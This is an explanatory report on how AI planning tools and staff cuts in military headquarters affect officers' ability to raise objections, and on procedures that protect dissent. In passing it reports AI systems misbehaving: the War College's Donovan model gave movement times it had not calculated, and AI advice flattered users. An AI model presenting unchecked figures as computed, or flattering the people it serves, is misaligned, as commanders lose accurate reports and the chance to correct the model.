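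In the adaptive design, "no decision is ever final", so an officer could in principle object at any time. But the plan might never stay the same long enough for a briefing, and an objection to one version could be out of date within an hour.

To test the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, history and sociology into Scale AI's Donovan platform. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to rate how well each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. The adaptive design scored 4.39 on average, the relational 3.90 and the networked 3.59. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers discussed the models' answers. No staff tried any of the designs, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative".

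The scores are only illustrative, and some are inconsistent. The report's summary says the adaptive design scored highest in every scenario, but its appendix puts the relational design ahead in the landing scenario, by 4.60 to 4.23. If the three scenarios count equally, as they do in the other designs' totals, the adaptive design's overall average is 4.23, not 4.39, though that is still the highest. More seriously, the models never scored a traditional staff, so the report has no measured comparison to support its claim that small staffs produce more workable options faster than large ones. Nobody measured how often each design would catch a bad plan, either.

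The Pentagon's AI office paid for Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, and Strohmeyer is an executive at Scale AI, as CSIS discloses on its page for the paper. Both organisations would benefit if armies adopted the paper's designs, though that does not make the designs wrong. Its main recommendation, to run years of experiments that compare different staffs on the same problems, is sensible.

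### What armies have cut so far

The public record of cuts is mostly American:

- In May 2025 the Army said it was eliminating 1,000 staff positions at its Pentagon headquarters and merging two large commands, according to the U.S. Army's *Letter to the Force*.
- The Army also planned to combine its headquarters in Japan with a task force and cut 170 positions, as *Here Are All the Big Cuts and Changes Coming to the Army* (2025) reports.
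- In December 2025 it formed a Western Hemisphere Command out of three existing commands, which Sampson (2025) describes in *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*.
- In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth was about to announce a 20% cut in posts for generals and admirals, according to Ali and Stewart (2026), in *Pentagon chief set to announce additional cuts in senior officer positions*.

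Officials gave reasons other than AI for the 2025 cuts. The letter says the Army wants to fill combat units with soldiers. AP's *Hegseth orders Army to cut costs by merging some commands and slashing jobs* quotes an Army spokesman who put the possible savings at nearly $40 billion over five years, a figure that covers the whole reorganisation, including old vehicles and aircraft. The letter lists AI as a separate aim, intended to speed up decisions in command posts. Hegseth wants AI-driven command and control in division, corps and theatre headquarters by 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*.

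AI may follow staff cuts instead of causing them. A chief of staff who has lost ten officers for budget reasons will welcome a tool that drafts annexes, and may later struggle to justify getting the officers back.

The XVIII Airborne Corps' small targeting team is still the best-known case of AI doing the work of many people, but it has not yet changed the wider Army. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that neither Army doctrine nor the size of fire support staffs elsewhere reflected the team's savings in staff. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes a newer command system that soldiers tested at Fort Irwin in July 2026 and that the service's leaders say is ready to scale. If it spreads, people may credit or blame software for the next staff cuts. No army appears to have said publicly that it abolished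 a staff section because AI had replaced it.

### What the War College found

Experiments at the US Army War College suggest that replacing staff officers with AI would have been premature, at least in 2025. In late May that year, the college used an AI system called Donovan in a week-long classified war game. Wilcox and Pfaff report that the system gave movement times without calculating them, could not reason about geography, and lost earlier exchanges unless somebody managed its memory. The faults remained because the programme that paid for the licences could not pay for repairs.

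AI may also fail to point out what a group has overlooked, which matters more for dissent. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which students on a course for Army strategists wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students, the scenario nor the model mentioned Taiwan. An extra colleague with some knowledge of China might well have asked about it. The evidence is only one facilitator's observation. The model might have raised Taiwan if someone had asked what the group was overlooking, but a group with a blind spot may not think to ask.

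Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such tools do not yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs. But today's models can write and run a program to calculate a movement table, and they can process far more of a conversation at once, so the complaints about arithmetic and memory are largely out of date. It is less clear how well models handle maps. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) still found inconsistent plans and poor handling of graphics, though newer models have surpassed those results too. How well a model handles terrain on a classified network also depends on the mapping tools available there.

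Better models may not stop players from defending a flawed plan because the machine approved it, as one player did at the War College, since they give players a better reason to trust the machine. Others in the military schools disagree with the War College. In War on the Rocks, a faculty member and a graduate of the Marine Command and Staff College draw on exercises in which a few students planned with language models to argue that the planning team itself should change to make use of the models.

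### Thirty officers or eight?

A simple calculation shows what a headquarters might lose. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw, and each officer independently has a 10% chance of both spotting it and raising it. With n officers, the chance that at least one does so is:

chance that somebody raises the flaw = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

By this calculation, a staff of 30 officers catches 96% of flaws and a staff of eight catches 57%.

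Those figures assume that officers overlook different things, which is less true when they share a model. Suppose they all use an AI summary that hides 40% of serious flaws. To keep each officer's overall chance of catching a flaw at 10%, assume that each catches a visible one one time in six. At least one of thirty officers now raises the flaw only 60% of the time, and at least one of eight does so 46% of the time. Thirty officers who share the summary therefore do barely better than eight who think independently. The summary harms the large staff more because variety was its main advantage.

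The number of layers also matters. In a tall hierarchy, an objection may have to pass through two superiors before it reaches the commander. If each superior forwards half the objections, an officer's 10% chance falls to 2.5%.

| How the staff works | 30 officers | 8 officers |
|---|---|---|
| Officers judge independently and speak directly to the commander | 96% | 57% |
| Officers speak directly but share a model that hides 40% of flaws | 60% | 46% |
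| Officers judge independently, but two superiors each forward half of the objections | 53% | 18% |

A commander is slightly more likely to hear an objection from eight officers who can raise it directly (57%) than from 30 whose objections go through two superiors (53%). This is the best argument for a flat headquarters. It also shows that a headquarters could get more dissent by removing the layers and keeping the officers.

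Using AI as another critic can recover some of the loss. If a model catches half of the flaws that eight officers miss, the chance of catching a flaw rises from 57% to 78%. To match 30 independent officers, the model would have to catch about 90% of the flaws the eight miss. A model that also wrote the plan is unlikely to catch even half, since it may miss the same flaws again when reviewing it.

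A larger staff also raises more mistaken objections. If each officer has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about each plan, the commander hears an average of three per plan from a staff of 30 and fewer than one from a staff of eight. But an officer who seems surplus may be the one who raises a crucial objection. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as a reason to keep human judgement in a staff. In the usual account, the captain of one submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a brigade chief of staff who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it.

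### Would eight officers speak more freely?

The 10% figure is the chance that an officer both sees the flaw and mentions it. Suppose officers in a large staff see it 20% of the time and mention it in half of those cases. If a small staff is so open that everyone who sees the flaw mentions it, each officer's chance of raising it doubles to 20%. The chance that at least one of eight officers raises it is then 83%, which recovers most of the loss. To reach 96%, each of the eight would need a chance of about 33%, so they would also have to see the flaw more often than officers in the large staff do.

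People may speak up more in small groups. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students hear over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were. Believing that others could hear made each student feel less responsible. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 84%, about the same as for one person alone.

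Everyone in the intercom experiment could recognise a seizure, but in a headquarters perhaps only two officers know that a bridge is too weak for tanks. Having fewer colleagues may make officers feel more responsible without giving them that knowledge. They may also have less time to look for it if eight people now do the work of 30.

Dissenters in a small staff are also more likely to stand alone. If each officer has the original 10% chance of raising the flaw, at least two will raise it 82% of the time in a staff of 30, but only 19% of the time in a staff of eight. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the group only about a quarter as often. A captain may find it harder to object alone in front of seven colleagues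 than as one of three objectors in a crowded room.

An AI recommendation could support the lone captain, but it could also support the majority. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, describe one way to combine human and AI judgements, which is to give the AI a vote in the group. With eight officers, it would have one vote in nine. If three officers usually follow its advice, it effectively decides four of the nine votes, and the captain needs all five others to defeat it. Silver and colleagues favour flatter structures and say AI would reduce planners' "reliance on individual expertise". This has both benefits and drawbacks for dissent, since objections often come from individual expertise.

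### What firms have done with middle and junior jobs

Studies of firms differ on which level of staff AI reduces. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (2023), by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, covers American firms in the 2010s, before chatbots. Firms that invested more in AI became flatter, with a larger share of junior workers and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff.

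Generative AI seems to have had a different effect. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. From early 2023, junior employment fell in firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment did not fall. The adopters mostly hired fewer juniors instead of dismissing the ones they had. Neither study can fully rule out that adopters differed from other firms in ways that also affected their hiring. Neither measured whether employees objected to bad decisions.

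If headquarters follow the older pattern, they will lose majors who filter captains' objections, and also majors who turn a captain's vague worry into an argument the commander will listen to. If they follow the newer one, they will lose the captains without dismissing anyone, because the next captain will go to another post. A firm that later runs short of experienced people can hire them from competitors, but an army has to develop nearly all its colonels from its own lieutenants. All three CSIS designs depend on highly trained officers who can tell when an agent is wrong, and without captains' posts those officers would need somewhere else to learn planning.

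Flattening can also leave the boss with less time to listen to each subordinate. Julie Wulf found in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive of a large American company had roughly doubled in twenty years, to almost ten, and that flattening often brought more control at the top. If a commander splits two hours a day equally among direct subordinates, five of them get 24 minutes each and ten get 12. The flat staff's advantage in the table disappears if the commander never has time to see the captains who have direct access.

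### Who leaves first, and which objections go with them?

The calculation assumes that all officers are equally able to spot a given error, but this depends on their expertise. Suppose only the three logistics officers can spot an error in the fuel plan, and each independently has a 50% chance of catching it. Together they have an 88% chance. Removing 20 infantry planners would not change that, but removing two logistics officers would lower it to 50%, and removing all three would leave nobody able to spot the error.

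Logistics is a likely early area for staff cuts. CSET picked ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions as two tasks that AI could help complete with fewer people. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The person who keeps such a spreadsheet usually knows what is wrong with it, for example that one battalion always reports its trucks as ready. If the headquarters connects the spreadsheet to an AI system and moves that person elsewhere, nobody is left to warn that the battalion's reports are unreliable.

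Intelligence analysts face a similar risk, because software can search and summarise reports faster than they can. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly cut its Arabic specialists as it turned to AI. An analyst who has followed one enemy general for ten years may object that an attack "isn't like him". A model may have processed all the same reports, but a small staff would need someone who knows enough about the general to ask it whether the attack fits his past behaviour.

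Lawyers raise a different kind of objection, since they may tell a commander that a workable plan is illegal. The networked design has agents for seven functions, including intelligence, fires and logistics, but none for law. Jensen and Strohmeyer do not discuss military lawyers. A model can explain the rules on protecting civilians, but it has no professional duty to insist on them and no right to go directly to the commander. The pressure on lawyers, too, has come from sources other than AI. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

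Some of the people best able to question a model may gain posts. The U.S. Army's *Army Human Resources continuous transformation* describes a review that could shrink some technical officer fields but would allow growth in operations research, whose officers build and check mathematical models of military problems. These officers could find a faulty assumption in an AI's fuel estimate, but they would be less likely to know that last night's rain had closed a road.

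A headquarters deciding which posts to cut will probably look at what each section produces. A logistics section produces fuel and ammunition tables, which software can also produce. The section's objections to plans are harder to count, because the most useful ones lead to quiet corrections before the briefing. Before cutting a post, a chief of staff could get a rough measure of them by asking which plans changed over the past year because of something the person in that post said.

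## Which procedures protect dissent when AI recommendations enter planning?

A captain who spots a flaw in a plan needs a way to get the objection to the commander and make somebody answer it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have several procedures for this, many introduced after disasters. The procedures assume that a person holds the disputed view and can explain it. When part of the view came from a model, a headquarters also has to decide who answers the objection and what the objector may see.

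### An objection with a signature

The U.S. Army's *Army Staffing Form* (2011), which accompanied papers to the Army's most senior leaders, lists the offices consulted and has a "non-concur" column where each could record its disagreement. In the Army's traditional staff study, a paper that analyses a problem and recommends a solution, the author also attaches a written reply to any nonconcurrence, so the decision-maker can read both sides.

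An officer interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* described how the Army probably handled a nonconcurrence when its personnel chief and chief engineer disagreed over choosing district engineers. A monitoring officer would have noticed the dispute and recommended that the Chief of Staff call both of them in, hear them and decide. The nonconcurrence didn't settle the dispute by itself, but it kept the paper from going through as if everyone agreed.

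Dissent has weaker protection in operational planning. The U.S. Army's 2014 staff manual reserved the seven planning steps for operations and gave a separate problem-solving process for other matters. An older U.S. Army manual put staff studies and decision papers in the chapter on problem solving. A captain can object in a war game, but probably has no form to sign and no right to a written reply unless the unit's own procedures provide them.

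The author of an AI-backed paper should still answer objections to it, because they chose to submit the model's work. The objector needs to see the prompt, the documents the model had and a note of what the author changed. Without these, a logistics captain can dispute a fuel figure but cannot find out where it came from. The author can also have a model write a confident, page-long rebuttal within a minute. To guard against this, a headquarters could accept only replies that cite something the captain can check, such as the depot's stock report.

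### Rules for intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies have stricter rules. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces them to a law that drew on the inquiries into the September 2001 attacks and into the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The rules themselves are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203. (ODNI is the office that oversees the agencies.) It has five general standards, such as objectivity, and nine rules of "tradecraft". Four of the nine bear directly on dissent:

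- Analysts describe the quality of their sources, data and methods.
- They separate evidence from assumptions and judgements.
- They assess plausible alternative explanations.
- They tell readers about significant differences of judgement, such as a disagreement between two agencies.

An agency's dissent should therefore reach the reader. A single analyst who thinks a report is biased can instead complain inside the agency and then to an ombuds, an independent official who handles complaints confidentially. Analysts can skip the internal complaint if they believe it would expose them. This process suits a complaint about months of slanted reports better than a doubt about an attack planned for tonight.

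The directive is still in force, and agencies must train their analysts in it every year, but compliance seems uneven. It assigns fixed ranges to probability terms, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". A veteran analyst and editor wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had handled used that scale. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill sent to the full Senate in May, would put the directive's standards into law and require most reports to include a section explaining how the analysts had applied several of them. The bill exempts reports of under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief, where a hidden disagreement could do the most harm.

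ICD 203 fits AI quite well, although it was not written for language models. A model counts as a method, the documents it drew on as sources, and any conclusion an analyst takes from it as a judgement the analyst must defend. Agreement between two answers from the same model is not equivalent to agreement between two agencies. But the directive covers only intelligence products, so an operations section could show the commander a decision matrix scored by a model without meeting any of these standards.

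### A duty to challenge, and a duty to explain

Britain's version followed the 2016 Chilcot report on the Iraq war, which criticised groupthink and a lack of challenge in government. *The Good Operation* (2018), a UK Ministry of Defence handbook for people who plan operations, ends with a one-page guide to "reasonable challenge". The handbook makes it everyone's duty to invite and offer challenge. Challengers should be polite, bring evidence and speak before it is too late to change course. Recipients should never belittle or sideline the challenger, and should explain why if they reject the challenge.

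The guide also says that challengers don't need to have a solution ready. This is useful when the plan is AI-backed and time is short, because a captain who doubts the plan has enough fuel can object by giving a reason, without offering an alternative plan. A commander who rejects the objection owes the captain an explanation, and "the model scored this option higher" is a weak one unless the commander knows how the model treated fuel.

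The handbook is guidance, not military doctrine. It recommends raising a challenge one-to-one or in a small meeting, which is good advice for a nervous captain but may leave no record. The UK Government (2018) called it "inconceivable" that Britain could now choose to commit combat troops without a full and challenging discussion among ministers, based on tested papers and formally minuted. That assurance concerns the top of government and is not evidence that junior officers in headquarters object more often than they did before 2016.

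### Official objectors

Some organisations assign staff to object. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate office to argue against its own prevailing assessments. The office sends its memos directly to the head of military intelligence and other decision-makers. Its chief used that access to raise objections before the Hamas attack of October 2023, but was no more successful than the ordinary analysts in convincing them.

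Such an office's work would be harder if it could not tell which findings came from software, as readers of Unit 8200's daily reports reportedly could not. It would need the model's original output, the intercepts behind it, and a named officer in the research division to answer its questions.

Military red teams do similar work. They challenge assumptions, represent the enemy's point of view and independently review plans for weaknesses. The U.S. Army's 2014 manual assigned a red team to every headquarters from division upwards and let brigades borrow one when required. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* reached its third edition in 2021. That same year, however, the U.S. Army closed the Fort Leavenworth school that had trained its red teams, shortly before language models became available as a cheap substitute.

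The Fort Polk captains recommend AI for red teaming, among other uses, which makes sense for a brigade that has no red team of its own. But an AI critic is less independent if it works from the planners' standing instructions and knows which route the commander favours. A human red team, however, should see the planners' instructions and prompts, because they may be the source of a flaw in the plan.

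### Does the objector have to mean it?

George Reedy, Lyndon Johnson's press secretary, thought colleagues discounted official objectors' arguments in advance because they assumed the objectors were only doing their job. He thought colleagues even welcomed the objections, which showed for the record that a debate had taken place.

Experiments partly support him. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. In a related experiment, the devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. This is the clearest experimental sign that a devil's advocate can make a group surer of itself without improving its decision, although the researchers measured people's thoughts and not how well a decision turned out.

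A year later, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement among members countered this tendency better than appointing a devil's advocate.

An appointed objector can still be better than none. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were more satisfied. A chief of staff should therefore look first for an officer who already has doubts, and appoint an objector only if nobody does.

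Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, suggests that staffs present each AI-generated way of framing a problem with an analysis of where it fails. Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, reports having seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. In Denzel's own planning team, models kept producing tidy accounts of the command's purpose, each of which failed in a different place. The planners compared these failures and advised the commander to accept that the headquarters had three distinct roles and no single purpose covering them all.

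That is one planner's account, with no comparison group. A 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues adds some support. A language model played devil's advocate while groups made decisions with AI advice. The groups showed signs of relying on the advice more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against the AI's recommendation. Writing a short case against the recommendation might take an officer 15 minutes. If the planners let the same model fill in a "limitations" box on every slide, the exercise would soon become the kind of ritual that Reedy described.

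### Who commits to a view first?

Officers could also write down their own estimates before they see the AI's output. This preserves evidence that would be lost if each officer privately deferred to the model and passed on only a conclusion. It also lets the staff see later how much the model changed each officer's estimate.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested whether delaying an AI's suggestion reduces overreliance on it. They asked 199 people to choose ingredients to replace in meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation straight away. People also liked them less, so a tired staff may well skip them.

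Writing down an estimate before seeing the AI's recommendation has a drawback. In a study reported in 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Committing to a reading seems to have made them less willing to change their minds. A staff can reduce this risk by asking officers for their evidence along with the estimate, such as "four days of fuel, because two tankers are broken", so that they can change the number without appearing to have made a mistake. Ten minutes should be enough to write down both.

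Having juniors speak first and the commander last is an old idea. Under the American Articles of War of 1806, members of a court-martial voted in order "beginning with the youngest in commission", so that nobody had to contradict a senior who had already voted. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leader withheld a personal opinion proposed more solutions and used more facts than groups whose leader stated one early.

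Hearing other people's views can also make people more confident than they should be. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions several times and showed some of them other people's answers in between. The answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. However, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a theoretical paper that having juniors speak first can be the wrong order when speakers care about looking well informed.

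Having junior officers speak first may not protect dissent if an AI recommendation is already on the screen. A junior officer who disagrees then has to contradict it, and everyone may know that the commander has read it too. It is safer for officers to write down their views and then speak in order from junior to senior. The AI recommendation comes next, and the commander speaks last. Staffs that draft with AI from the first hour cannot follow this order for everything, but they can follow it for judgements such as which assumption is weakest or how much weight to give supply. Hearing from eight officers for a minute each takes eight minutes.

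### Labels and saved prompts

A provenance label shows whether a statement came from a person, a model or both, and from what sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require a similar label for intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. The label would disclose the use of AI, identify the system, and state what it did and whom to contact with questions. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the material. The contact may be the most useful part for dissenters because it gives them someone to ask.

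Labeling a contribution only as "AI-assisted" could backfire. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label did not protect people from flattery, and in the Korean group discussions it gave some seniors a reason to ignore a junior's point. Such a label might therefore do little to reduce the influence of a bad recommendation, but lead senior officers to dismiss a good objection that a captain had drafted with a model's help.

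It would be better to label individual claims:

- "Fuel on hand: four days. Depot, by telephone, 21:30."
- "Travel time: six hours. Model estimate, not checked."

Software can fill in the model's name. An officer might need a minute for each of the ten or so claims the decision depends on.

If staff saved their prompts, a second officer could check whether a question had suggested its own answer, then run it again without the commander's preference, which takes about ten minutes. Britain's *The Good Operation* already tells staffs to record key decisions and the reasons for them, and prompts could be added to that record. No experiment appears to have tested whether saving prompts helps dissenters, and it could hurt them. A captain will hesitate to ask a model what is wrong with the colonel's plan if the colonel can read the question. A headquarters could avoid this by keeping only the prompts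 behind material that enters the plan.

### Who signs for the machine's work?

In their Modern War Institute article, the Fort Polk captains call for "named validators by product class", meaning that one officer must check each kind of AI-drafted product before anyone relies on it. They also want a single authoritative copy of each document and a way to track versions. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these measures is worse off than one that doesn't use AI.

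Their section chiefs caught serious errors, which is some evidence for the idea. A 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also supports it. People using an automated aid made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Naming one officer also keeps everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked.

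A validator might need 20 minutes to check each product, and must be free to withhold approval even when the author is more senior. Validation protects a staff from errors more than it protects dissent, because a validator can confirm that the phase lines are in the right order but may have no say on whether the attack is wise.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that units appoint a Responsible AI officer to record the system's flaws and users' mistakes and report them to a higher authority. The only evidence offered is an analogy with the services' existing accident-reporting programmes. A report might take 15 minutes, and it would come too late to help the plan that prompted it, but it could help the next dissenter. For example, a captain who thinks the tool underestimates travel times would have a much stronger argument if six cases were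 already on record.

The log would help dissenters more if it also recorded objections the staff had overruled that later proved right. The Senate bill covers a narrower range of incidents. It would have the intelligence agencies track compromises to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems, so a wrong travel time from a model nobody had tampered with would probably not count.

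### Fourteen hours, and then one

Suppose a brigade has 24 hours to plan and wants the commander's decision after 14, which leaves 10 hours to write and check the order. The times below are invented, but they show roughly how long a full set of safeguards might take.

| Hours | Planning step | Safeguards | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Receipt of mission | The chief of staff names the validators and checks that the system is saving prompts | 5 minutes |
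| 1–5 | Mission analysis | Sections write down their main assumption and worry before opening the AI draft (10 minutes); validators check the draft (20) | 30 minutes |
| 5–8 | Course of action development | The commander gives criteria but no favourite; a red teamer or an officer from outside the planning team looks for flaws | None, since the review runs alongside |
| 8–11 | Course of action analysis | Juniors report first on what went wrong in the war game | 10 minutes |
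| 11–13 | Course of action comparison | Sections agree the weights before a model scores the options (10); an officer writes the case against the AI recommendation (15); planners label the key claims (10) | 35 minutes |
| 13–14 | Decision brief | Juniors speak first (8); sections state any nonconcurrence, and the commander answers it and decides (12) | 20 minutes |

The total is 100 minutes, about 12% of the 14 hours. If AI saves the staff three hours of typing, the staff can do all of this and still finish 80 minutes earlier than before. The temptation will be to use all three hours to finish sooner.

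Now suppose that the enemy moves and the commander must decide within an hour. The borrowed red team, the written nonconcurrence with its written reply and the argument over weights all have to go. A shorter set could survive:

1. Each officer writes one line before seeing the AI's output (two minutes).
2. A validator checks the two figures on which the plan depends, by telephone if necessary (six minutes).
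3. An officer gives the strongest case against the recommendation (three minutes).
4. Eight officers speak for 30 seconds each, juniors first (four minutes).
5. The chief of staff notes any remaining objection and the commander's reason for overruling it (two minutes).

That takes 17 minutes, more than a quarter of the hour. The system can save prompts automatically, and a briefer can label a claim by saying "the model's figure, and nobody has checked it". If 17 minutes is too long, the written line and the telephone call are probably the steps to keep. Staff may learn a fact on the call that changes the decision, and the written lines will show afterwards who had doubts and why.

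### Which of these have armed forces adopted?

By late 2026, no armed force appears to have published a rule that officers must record their own judgement before they see an AI recommendation, or that juniors must speak before a model's ranking goes on the screen. Most existing rules concern intelligence reports. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI signed a standard for citing public and commercial information, which covers services powered by AI. A month later ODNI signed *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive on how the intelligence agencies govern and manage AI. The labelling rule in the Senate bill would go further, but would apply only to intelligence agencies and only to targeting.

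Britain's challenge guide and Israel's devil's advocate office cover AI-backed assessments only because they cover every assessment. A 2024 British directive on dependable AI requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it, but those officers work far above the level of a brigade's planning cell. Denzel's team in Japan and the brigade at Fort Polk developed their own practices, and neither account mentions an Army-wide or joint rule that required them to do so.

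A brigade commander can put most of these measures into the unit's standing procedures now. It helps to do this in advance because a staff with an hour to plan will not stop to agree on who speaks first. The Fort Polk captains also advise writing the limits on AI into those procedures before the unit comes under operational pressure.
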